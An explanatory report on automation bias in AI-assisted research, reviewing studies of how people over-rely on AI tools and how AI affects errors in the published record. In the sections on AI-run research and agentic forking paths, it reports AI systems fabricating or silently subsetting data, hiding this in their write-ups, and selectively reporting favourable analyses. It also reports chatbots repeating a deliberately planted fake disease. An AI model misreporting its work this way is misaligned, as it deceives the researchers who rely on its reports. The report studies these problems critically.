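| They could check the aid against the gauges | 3.84 |
| They must check it | 3.31 |
| They must check it, and people tend to make omission and commission errors with such aids | 2.59 |

Only the third group did significantly better than the others. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen made no difference. Adding a second crew member made no difference either, although the co-pilots had to solve arithmetic problems as well as watch gauges.

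None of these measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. A likely reason is that a wrong instruction gives people an occasion to remember the warning, but they have no such occasion when the aid gives no instruction. A researcher who has learned that chatbots invent references may look up each one, but has no similar cue to look for an important paper that the chatbot left out.

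A warning can also be specific to the case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors diagnosed six patients with optional ChatGPT advice, which was wrong in three cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light and numerical rating for each recommendation. The rating was the average judgement of three LLMs from different developers. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

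The trial tested the general figure and the traffic light together, so either could be responsible for the result. The traffic light also gave the doctors new information, in the form of a second opinion from three other models. This probably worked better in the trial than it would elsewhere, because the researchers had planted the errors and the other models were unlikely to repeat them. When a question is difficult for all the models, they can make the same errors.

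### Time pressure and effort

Rosbach and colleagues tested time pressure directly. Pathologists judged the same 20 images twice, once with AI advice and once without, at least two weeks apart. Each time, they had a time limit for half of the images. The advice came from a real detection program, which was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

Time pressure did not make the pathologists abandon correct judgements more often. A judgement counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the threshold for a common genetic test. But when the pathologists did abandon a correct judgement under time pressure, their final estimates were further from the truth. Time pressure also led them to give the AI's figure more weight in general, though still slightly less than their own earlier estimate.

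Relying on AI when time is short is partly sensible, because people's own estimates also get worse. In the same experiment, the AI offset some of the accuracy lost to the time limit. Time pressure increased reliance on automation in some of the earlier experiments that Rosbach and colleagues review, and reduced it in others.

In Beck and colleagues' experiment on company emissions data, people corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took a little extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The finding about effort is one of the easier ones to apply to research, because the task was close to real data extraction and software can easily make rejecting a suggestion as quick as accepting it.

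### Accountability

In the 1999 flight experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both types. Making people answer for their results might reduce deference, but experiments have had mixed results. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared when the experimenters held students accountable. *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes a similar experiment with professional pilots, in which accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for their performance did check the automation more, but they may have been more careful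 to begin with.

Professional pilots are already accountable for their flights, so an experimenter can add little accountability. Scientists may be more like the pilots than like the students, since they already publish under their own names. A penalty could still change their behaviour if it made a neglected check worth their time. In the earlier reference-list example, a 40-minute check was not worthwhile for an author who expected to lose 4 hours from an uncaught fake. The expected loss would have to rise to about 14 hours to justify the check. If an author would lose 500 hours of work to a one-year ban, a 2% chance of receiving it would add the 10 hours needed.

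Accountability can also increase deference. Two of the radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study said they would feel compelled by the legal risk to follow up an aneurysm the software had marked, even if they doubted it was there. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a related pattern among trainee radiologists. When the AI's estimate was wrong, trainees who had rated the image correctly still changed the patient's treatment plan to match the AI 19.4% of the time.

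People who expect blame choose the decision that is easiest to defend. An editor who overrules an AI report of flawed statistics in a paper risks blame that they would avoid by following it. Holding people accountable for whether they checked properly should be safer than holding them accountable for disagreeing with the AI.

### Explanations and citations

Evidence suggests that explaining an AI system's reasons does not generally help people recognise its mistakes, although many designers expected it to. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. The review that Vanderbilt summarises concludes that explanations can lead clinicians to trust incorrect advice.

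Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone, according to the summary of work by Vasconcelos and colleagues in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). A quotation from a trial report that contains the patient numbers meets this condition because the reader can confirm the figure in seconds. But judging a paragraph that argues a trial has a low risk of bias takes about as much skill as judging the trial, so the paragraph may simply make the conclusion more persuasive.

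Citations can have the same problem. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered questions alone and then with an LLM, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. The researchers separately examined cases where the doctor and the model had disagreed, and whether the answer came with a source that supported it.

| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
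|---|---|---|
| Doctors who were wrong and adopted the model's right answer | 34% | 77% |
| Doctors who were right and kept their answer when the model was wrong | 92% | 35% |

When an AI model disagreed with them and gave no supporting citation, doctors adopted 34% of its right answers and 8% of its wrong ones. When it gave a citation, they adopted 77% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones. Citations made doctors much more willing to switch but worse at telling good advice from bad. Overall accuracy could still improve if the model is right in more than 57% of disagreements, because the 43-point rise in right answers adopted would then outweigh the 57-point rise in wrong ones.

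Citations were not assigned at random, and the doctors themselves judged whether a source supported the answer. Those who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. The result is still relevant to researchers, who are used to treating a reference as a sign that a claim has evidence.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

People should anchor less on an AI's answer if they commit to their own before seeing it. *Trusting the Tool* cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which this and other ways of making people think first reduced over-reliance. The order may matter less for accuracy than for deference. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own.

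Deciding before seeing the model's answer takes longer, because the person has to do the work the model was meant to do for them. In the evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet for data extraction, extracting an article by hand took about 240 minutes, and checking the model's work took about 60. Deciding first on every item would eliminate all the time saved.

Doing so for a random tenth of the items would take about 24 minutes and still save most of the time. The comparison would also show how often the model is wrong on this material, so the researcher would know how carefully to check the rest. The full time is easier to justify for a judgement that decides a whole paper, such as whether a study's design supports its main claim.

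### Giving the checker more than the paper

People and machines both check research better if they can see how it was done. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two AI systems that carry out studies and write them up without human help. The systems sometimes created their own data or used only part of the data provided, without saying so in their write-ups. They also favoured experiments that had done well on the test data, which inflates the results.

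Luo and colleagues then asked an LLM to detect such problems. With only the finished paper, it classified 51% of cases correctly, about what guessing would achieve if half of the papers had a problem. With the code and the logs of the whole process, it got 74% right. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require both the code and the logs for AI-generated research.

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) gave such records to people as well. Their research system saves every step it takes, and a separate "audit agent" can search the records, answer questions and rerun analyses. They had the system's records written up as a paper, then altered the paper to misreport some of the results. Eight reviewers then had an hour each to find errors. Four had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the records and the audit agent.

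| | Paper and code | Also records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The difference is very large, but eight people is a very small sample, and the researchers were testing their own system. The reviewers with the agent also had the extra records, so the trial does not show how much the agent itself contributed. That group made 19 reports that matched no planted error. These could be genuine flaws in the paper or false alarms that reviewers accepted from the agent, and measuring over-reliance would require checking which they were. In one session, a reviewer disputed an error the agent had reported, citing a figure as evidence, and the agent withdrew the claim, so at least one reviewer was not simply copying the agent.

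This trial used a paper by an AI system that kept unusually complete records. Most human researchers don't log every analysis they try, so an audit agent would have less to search.

### Errors that no system found

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested how well AI systems find errors when given only the paper. Litvak planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers, some by changing the text and others by deleting something important, then had general-purpose models and two commercial review tools look for them. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Litvak also cites another group's test, which planted errors in papers from eight subject areas. The highest detection rate there was similar, at 71.6%.

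Pooling helped because the systems partly found different errors. But seven errors, all of them omissions, escaped every system, and even one would have been very unlikely to do so if the systems' misses had been independent. For example, Litvak had removed two things from one paper, the details of its preregistration (a public plan that researchers file before collecting data) and the statement that it reported every measure. No system flagged either omission.

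The audit agents had a similar weakness. In one of Queen and colleagues' tests, an altered report omitted the warning that the same data had been used both to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three AI auditors missed this, although the evidence was in the records they could search.

If a system never catches a certain type of error, a clean report from it is no evidence that the error is absent. A reviewer who stops looking after such a report makes the same kind of omission error as the students who trusted a silent aid. A list of what every paper must contain could help, because somebody would then have to answer whether each required statement is there, but Litvak did not test this.

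Litvak also did not measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper, and only about seven of those 51 corresponded to planted errors. Some of the others may have been right, since the original papers also had flaws. At three minutes per comment, an author would need more than two and a half hours to go through them. Running the system cost about 30 cents per paper, so the main burden is the author's time. It's also unclear whether planted errors resemble the ones researchers make, and current models may do better than those Litvak ran between March and June 2026.

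### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can avoid much of automation bias by checking proofs in Lean. A mathematician or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The program accepts a proof only if no step is missing, so fluent writing and a good reputation make no difference.

In the checking rule, the chance *d* of catching a logical error is close to 1, and checking takes some computer time (*c*), even for the 17-million-line proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Nobody has to decide how much to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

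As Celik and Al-Hashimi point out, Lean checks the logic of a proof, not whether its formal statement and definitions express the intended problem. Mathematicians still have to judge that, and a small slip can make a theorem worthless. If someone accidentally defined a "special number" as one that is both even and odd, Lean would accept a proof that every special number is larger than a billion, because there are no special numbers to contradict it. But the statement and definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, so experts can concentrate on the part that needs their judgement.

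Most research cannot be checked entirely by formal rules. A program can confirm that code runs and that a table adds up, but not whether a survey question measures trust or whether two groups of patients were comparable. The closest approach is to separate the parts of a study that a fixed procedure can check from those that need judgement. Zhu and colleagues did this when they used fixed code for the statistics in an AI-run workflow.

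### The PAUSE protocol

Celik and Al-Hashimi propose a routine for those judgements. Researchers can explore freely with an AI system, but they stop when one of its contributions is about to become the basis for a decision. There are four such points: choosing a hypothesis, putting a method to the test, turning a result into a claim, and carrying the claim into a paper, proposal or thesis. Researchers should also stop if several conclusions depend on an unchecked assumption or if the contribution is outside their expertise. They then go through five steps, whose initials spell PAUSE:

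1. **Pin down the claim.** State in one's own words exactly what is to be decided, and separate what the AI suggested from what one already knew.
2. **Ask and challenge.** Look for an objection or an observation that could change the decision.
3. **Uncover assumptions and alternatives.** Work out what has to be true for the claim to hold, and whether another explanation fits the same facts.
4. **Scrutinise the evidence.** Read the cited passage, test the code or verify the steps of the argument. Asking the model to criticise its own answer is not enough.
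5. **Exercise judgement.** Accept, revise, reject or defer the contribution, and record the checks, the reason and anything still unresolved.

They illustrate this with an imagined team whose AI has designed a controller for a robot. The controller performs well in simulation, and the team is about to treat this as evidence that it is ready. During the pause, the team realizes that nobody has compared the simulated sensor noise with measurements from the real sensors, and that it tuned the old controller less carefully than the new one. The team checks the noise, schedules hardware tests and postpones its decision.

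Celik and Al-Hashimi report no test of the protocol. They propose an experiment comparing it with unrestricted AI use, an ordinary checklist and a simple delay of the same length, using tasks with planted flaws. The delay is a useful comparison because extra time alone might account for any benefit.

The protocol makes people think before they accept an answer and directs them to evidence outside the conversation, and existing research supports both practices. But only telling students that they must verify the aid did not significantly reduce their errors, and researchers under pressure could fill in the record without doing the checks. Celik and Al-Hashimi recognise this danger and suggest judging a pause by the check it records. They also recommend matching the depth of the pause to the stakes, since frequent interruptions would disrupt exploratory work.

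### Measures, evidence and costs

Of the measures below that depend on human behaviour, only the audit agent had a trial in which people checked a research paper.

| Measure | Evidence | Main cost or drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced checkers | Deferred less in two studies of radiologists, but made many errors in one | Experts' time; experience may not carry over to new methods |
| Teaching people about both types of error | Students followed a third fewer wrong instructions but missed as many unannounced events | A short briefing |
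| On-screen reminder to verify | No effect on students | Almost none |
| Case-by-case warnings from other models | Raised doctors' scores by 7.6 points when errors were planted | Other models may share natural errors |
| More time | Pathologists gave the AI less weight without a time limit | Slower work |
| Accountability | Helped students but had no significant effect on pilots | Can make people follow the machine to avoid blame |
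| Explanations and citations | Help when they make checking easy; otherwise they can make errors more persuasive | Reading the sources |
| Deciding first | Reduced over-reliance in experiments | Most of the time saved, unless limited to a sample |
| Access to logs and code | Raised an AI auditor's accuracy from 51% to 74% | Keeping and sharing complete records |
| Audit agent with records | Four reviewers found 3.5 planted errors each, compared with 0.25 for four without it | Unknown number of false alarms |
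| Pooling several AI reviewers | Found 93 of 100 planted errors, but missed seven omissions | Hours of sorting through comments |
| Machine-checked proof | Settles whether the conclusion follows from the formal statement | Writing the proof formally; unsuitable for most empirical claims |
| PAUSE protocol | No test reported | Researchers' time at each decision |

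## Effects on the published record

Less checking does not always let more errors through, because a tool may make fewer mistakes to begin with. The number of errors in the literature also depends on how many papers researchers write and how many errors reviewers catch.

### How many errors reach print

A simple account multiplies four quantities:

errors published = papers × errors per paper × share missed by authors × share missed by reviewers

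Here "errors per paper" means errors in the first draft, and the reviewers' share covers only errors that the authors missed. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, and each first draft contains two errors. Authors miss 40% of the errors, and reviewers miss 80% of those that remain. A new tool then halves the number of errors per draft.

| | Papers | Errors per draft | Missed by authors | Missed by reviewers | Errors published |
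|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 1,000 | 2 | 40% | 80% | 640 |
| With the tool, same checking | 1,000 | 1 | 40% | 80% | 320 |
| Authors check less | 1,000 | 1 | 70% | 80% | 560 |
| Authors hardly check | 1,000 | 1 | 90% | 80% | 720 |
| Authors check less and write more | 1,200 | 1 | 70% | 80% | 672 |

The total rises above its old level only if the other three factors together more than double. If the authors' checking is the only one that changes, the total passes its old level once they miss more than 80% of errors. In the last row, each paper has fewer errors than before (0.56 compared with 0.64), but the field has more errors to correct.

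Abandoning checks does less harm when the checks were already weak. If authors had been missing 60% of errors, no longer checking at all would multiply the total by only 1.67, and the better tool would still leave fewer errors overall. Existing checks are often weak. In the code-checking experiment, even teams without ChatGPT missed nearly four in five known errors, and *FLAWS* (2025) cites controlled studies in which expert reviewers overlooked major errors and recommended acceptance. In fields like these, if the total rises, growth in the number of papers is a more likely cause than reduced checking.

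Submissions to ICLR rose from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026 (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025, *To Err Is Human*), though much of that growth probably reflects the boom in AI research rather than AI assistance. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, argues that autonomous agents will widen the gap between what science produces and what people can check, perhaps by a factor of 250 to 30,000 within five years. That range assumes that the length of task an agent can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months while human checking capacity stays the same. It is a poor guide to the size of the gap, because longer tasks do not mean proportionally more papers or errors, and the calculation leaves out checking by AI.

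The four-factor account also treats all errors alike, although a wrong conclusion drawn from a model's labels usually matters more than a fabricated reference. It leaves out papers that mislead without containing an error.

### Opposite conclusions without a major error

Analysing a dataset involves many choices, such as how to measure the outcome and which other variables to control for. Researchers who try several combinations may report one that suits them, even without meaning to. Statisticians call this the garden of forking paths. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) tests whether AI agents do the same.

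In one experiment, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 received data on four questions. These concerned the effect of immigration on public support for welfare, of coffee drinking on health, of social media on teenagers' mental health, and of gut bacteria on body weight. For each question, 20 agents received a short paragraph stating one belief and 20 received a paragraph stating the opposing belief. All were instructed to analyse the data rigorously, and none were asked for a particular result. Each agent ran analyses in batches of ten, up to 100, looking at the results after each batch, and then chose one analysis to report.

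AI agents with opposing beliefs reached different conclusions on all four questions. On immigration, the gap between the two sides' average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views who analysed the same data. A smaller gap remained even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures, which removed any real link with attitudes to welfare.

GPT-5.4 found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%). Reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields assessed 40 analyses, three to each, and at least two of the three passed 31 (78%), including analyses from both sides. These reviewers agreed with each other only modestly. They saw a structured summary of each analysis and not the code, but readers of a journal article usually see little more.

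The agents' logs show how the gap arose. The pro- and anti-immigration agents had nearly identical results after the first ten analyses, but then they explored different options. For example, an agent could measure immigration by the number of immigrants already in a country or by the number arriving. The first measure mostly gave negative effects on support for welfare. The second gave positive effects more often, and pro-immigration agents used it more. When a simple analysis gave a negative result, an anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence, while a pro-immigration agent adjusted for differences between countries that might have distorted it. The agents also tended to report results that fitted their assigned belief better than their average analysis did.

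This seems to conflict with the experiment by Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, in which an anti-immigration prompt did not change agents' overall estimates. The number of attempts may explain the difference, since the gap in the newer study started near zero and grew as the agents saw more results.

If researchers run 100 analyses and report only one, a check for major errors cannot catch the problem, because the reported analysis may be sound. Readers are misled because they don't see the other 99. Even 20 independent analyses at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result when there is no real effect. The real figure would be lower because analyses of the same data overlap, but a reader who sees only the significant one will assume a 5% risk of a false positive.

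Human researchers have always been able to search for a convenient result, but it used to take a lot of work. Each AI agent ran about 100 analyses in roughly 15 minutes, at a cost of $1.68.

The same low cost makes selective reporting easier to detect. Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 analyses of the immigration question that had passed AI review, from agents with positive, negative and neutral views. They then calculated how extreme a published result was among them:

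*m* = 2 × the smaller of two shares: analyses with a result at or below the published one, and analyses with a result at or above it

If 1% of the analyses gave a result at least as negative as the published one, *m* would be 0.02. If published results were typical of the collection, 5% of them would have an *m* below 0.05. The share was 13.5% among the human teams' results and 40% among their statistically significant results, compared with 16.7% among the agents' significant results.

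The main use of *m* would be to show reviewers which choices need a justification. A low *m* does not prove that a result is wrong, because an unusual analysis may be the best one. The value of *m* also depends on which analyses the agents generate, although rebuilding the collection of analyses with a different agent gave very similar rankings.

The reviewers who passed these reports did not show automation bias, because each report summarized a single analysis and contained no sign of the search that produced it. A researcher who accepted an agent's final report without opening its log would come closer to showing it, but the experiment included no such researcher.

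### Hypotheses that nothing will happen

The published record also depends on which ideas researchers test. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared hypotheses from LLMs with those of working scientists. They used a model to extract the research question, background and authors' hypotheses from each of 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine. Then 26 LLMs, including GPT-4.1 and o3, proposed hypotheses from the question and background alone. The researchers invited the preprints' authors to rate five of these hypotheses for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue them. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 provided 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

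The models rarely proposed that an expected effect would be absent. For example, scientists predicted in one paper that changing the political mix of people's social media feeds for six months would not change their feelings about the opposing party. GPT-4o and o3 both predicted effects. Scientists proposed such a null hypothesis in 0.8% of papers, and nearly all the models did so in fewer than 0.4%. In 90.6% of the cases where scientists had proposed one, none of the models did. Models with web access had the same weakness.

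Null hypotheses matter because a well-supported finding of no effect can save other researchers from pursuing a dead end. Bao and colleagues suggest that models learned to avoid proposing them because journals seldom publish null results. The comparison between models and scientists is not entirely fair to the models, since the scientists may have had preliminary data and the study tested only one round of suggestions. However, models that reason before answering produced hypotheses about as diverse as the scientists', which is some evidence against fears of a monoculture.

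AI judges also rated nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, and their ratings correlated only weakly with the scientists' (0.35 at most). On a novelty scale from 1 to 9, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave LLM hypotheses an average of 6.67 and the scientists' own 4.36. If journals or funders relied on such judges, weak ideas would pass more easily.

The scientists did not simply defer to the models. They preferred hypotheses that seemed likely to be true over novel ones, and they favored hypotheses that resembled their own work. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the AI hypotheses even when they rated them just as highly. The difference between the least and most cited researchers in a field was small, at 0.16 points (about 8% of a standard deviation).

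That result suggests under-reliance, because it means scientists turned down ideas for reasons unrelated to the ideas' rated quality. But senior scientists may have had fuller research plans, and the survey did not ask them to rate other people's hypotheses for comparison. All respondents knew the ideas came from AI, and nobody tested whether the hypotheses were true.

### Null statements in 39 million papers

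Bao and colleagues then looked for a similar pattern in the abstracts of 38.9 million medical and social science papers from 2010 to 2025. They used a classifier to identify any statement of no effect, whether a prediction or a finding. On average, 74% of medical abstracts and 77% of social science abstracts contained none. These shares had been falling before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 but then rose sharply, especially in medicine, where AI research is more common.

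This trend cannot show that LLMs were the cause. The researchers did not know who had used an LLM, and anything else that changed after 2022 could have contributed. The survey result could explain only a small part of the trend. If null hypotheses are as rare in the wider literature as in the preprints, losing all of them would raise the share of papers without a null statement by less than one percentage point. Studies also take months or years to complete, so ideas from ChatGPT could hardly have affected the papers that appeared soon after its release.

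When Bao and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019, the proportion of null statements did not change, so polishing alone probably does not explain the trend. LLMs might still have contributed in other ways, for example by steering researchers towards questions with large datasets, where non-significant results are rarer.

### From papers to guidelines

A published error can spread into work by people who never saw the original paper. The best evidence comes from clinical trials that journals later retracted, mostly because of problems with the data. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (2025), Xu, Fan and colleagues identified 1,330 of these trials and found that 312 had contributed data to 847 systematic reviews. They recalculated 3,902 pooled results without the retracted trials. The effect changed direction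 in 8.4% of these results, and 16.0% gained or lost statistical significance.

A 2006 review pooled 19 trials of two nausea drugs and found that patients on droperidol had a 36% higher risk of nausea than those on the other drug. Removing the retracted trials left only three, which showed no clear difference.

In 68 reviews, the change was large enough to alter what at least one result implied, and 157 guideline documents had drawn on those reviews. Those guidelines did not necessarily give bad advice. For example, one on nausea after surgery cited the droperidol review but did not use that comparison.

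Corrections spread much less well. Of the 847 reviews, 324 appeared after a journal had retracted at least one of the trials they included. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that researchers corrected only 5% of systematic reviews after a retraction. Little of this involves AI, but an error from an AI tool could spread and go uncorrected in the same way.

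LLMs can also pass on retracted work. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted papers. Depending on the model, they described 82% to 88% as not retracted. Web access could help, but only if the model looks up the paper's status.

### From papers to training data and back

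The meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" has appeared in about two dozen papers. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traced it to two articles from the 1950s. The software used to digitise them joined "vegetative" in one column of text to "electron" in the next. The phrase reappeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably through mistranslation, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

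Snoswell and colleagues then gave language models passages from the original articles to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The phrase persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. It most likely came from Common Crawl, a collection of web pages that developers use to train models.

Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that a nonsense phrase got past reviewers and editors at several journals. It is harder to show that LLMs put the phrase into the later papers, because mistranslation or copying by paper mills could also explain its appearance.

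In another case, Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg planted the error deliberately by inventing an eye condition called bixonimania. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team published two blog posts and two preprints about it, starting in early 2024. One preprint stated that the entire paper was made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. By April 2024, Copilot and Gemini were describing the condition as real.

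A peer-reviewed paper then cited the work and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says this citation made the chatbots treat the condition as more credible. The journal later retracted the paper.

Some of the chatbots probably found the material through web search, since they repeated it too soon for training to be the obvious explanation. It is unclear whether the researchers who cited the preprint found it through a chatbot, but opening the preprint would have exposed the hoax, so the citation easily meets the second test for automation bias.

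### Errors that AI finds

AI tools can also remove errors, including some that have been in print for years. Bianchi and colleagues built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers from two AI conferences and a journal. The checker searched only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated figures, and flagged an average of 4.7 per paper. One paper overstated the size of a dataset a hundredfold.

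The researchers checked 316 of the flags themselves and confirmed 263 (83%). They also planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If those rates hold generally, the papers contained about 6.5 objective mistakes each (4.7 flags per paper × 0.83 ÷ 0.6). Most were minor, but between 24% and 36% of papers, depending on the venue, had at least one flag for a mistake that might affect the results or how readers understand them.

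The number of flags per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The study did not compare research done with and without AI, so it cannot show whether AI contributed to the rise.

Newer models are also good at finding errors. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen papers in his areas of mathematics. It flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five, including a faulty proof in a paper he had co-written. *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (N + 1, 2026) reports that LLMs found methodological errors in clinical studies better than people did, with Claude Opus 5.5 scoring 99%.

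People can also place too much trust in a list of errors produced by a machine. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) criticises a widely shared audit in which Claude Opus 5.5 supposedly found 872 major errors in astrophysics papers. The audit screened about 50,000 papers for problems such as plagiarism, but the 872 errors came from only 659 that it examined in detail. Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist, checked a few of the alleged errors. The first concerned a paper's claim that simulations matched observations of galaxies. Torrey thought the claim was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and said the AI's correction relied too heavily on one calibration that the field generally avoids. He had co-written work that criticised the same claim, so he was not simply defending the paper. He checked too few cases to show how many of the 872 errors were real.

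Older models raise far more false alarms. Thelwall asked three open models whether articles contained "clear errors" in their methods. One of them, Gemma 3, flagged at least 97% of the articles it assessed in every journal. A manual check of 30 articles found only two plausible cases, and many of the other claims were wrong or trivial.

Adding an AI check to the four-factor account shows why the net effect is hard to predict. In the worst row of the table, where authors hardly check, 720 errors reach print. If a checker caught 60% of them and authors verified and fixed what it flagged, 288 would remain, far fewer than the 640 before anyone used the tool. But if a similar model had helped to write the papers, the checker might miss the same errors. If it caught only 10%, 648 would remain, slightly more than the original 640.

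To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers would have to count confirmed errors in comparable papers produced with and without AI. None of these studies did so, and AI's effect on the quality of the literature remains unsettled.
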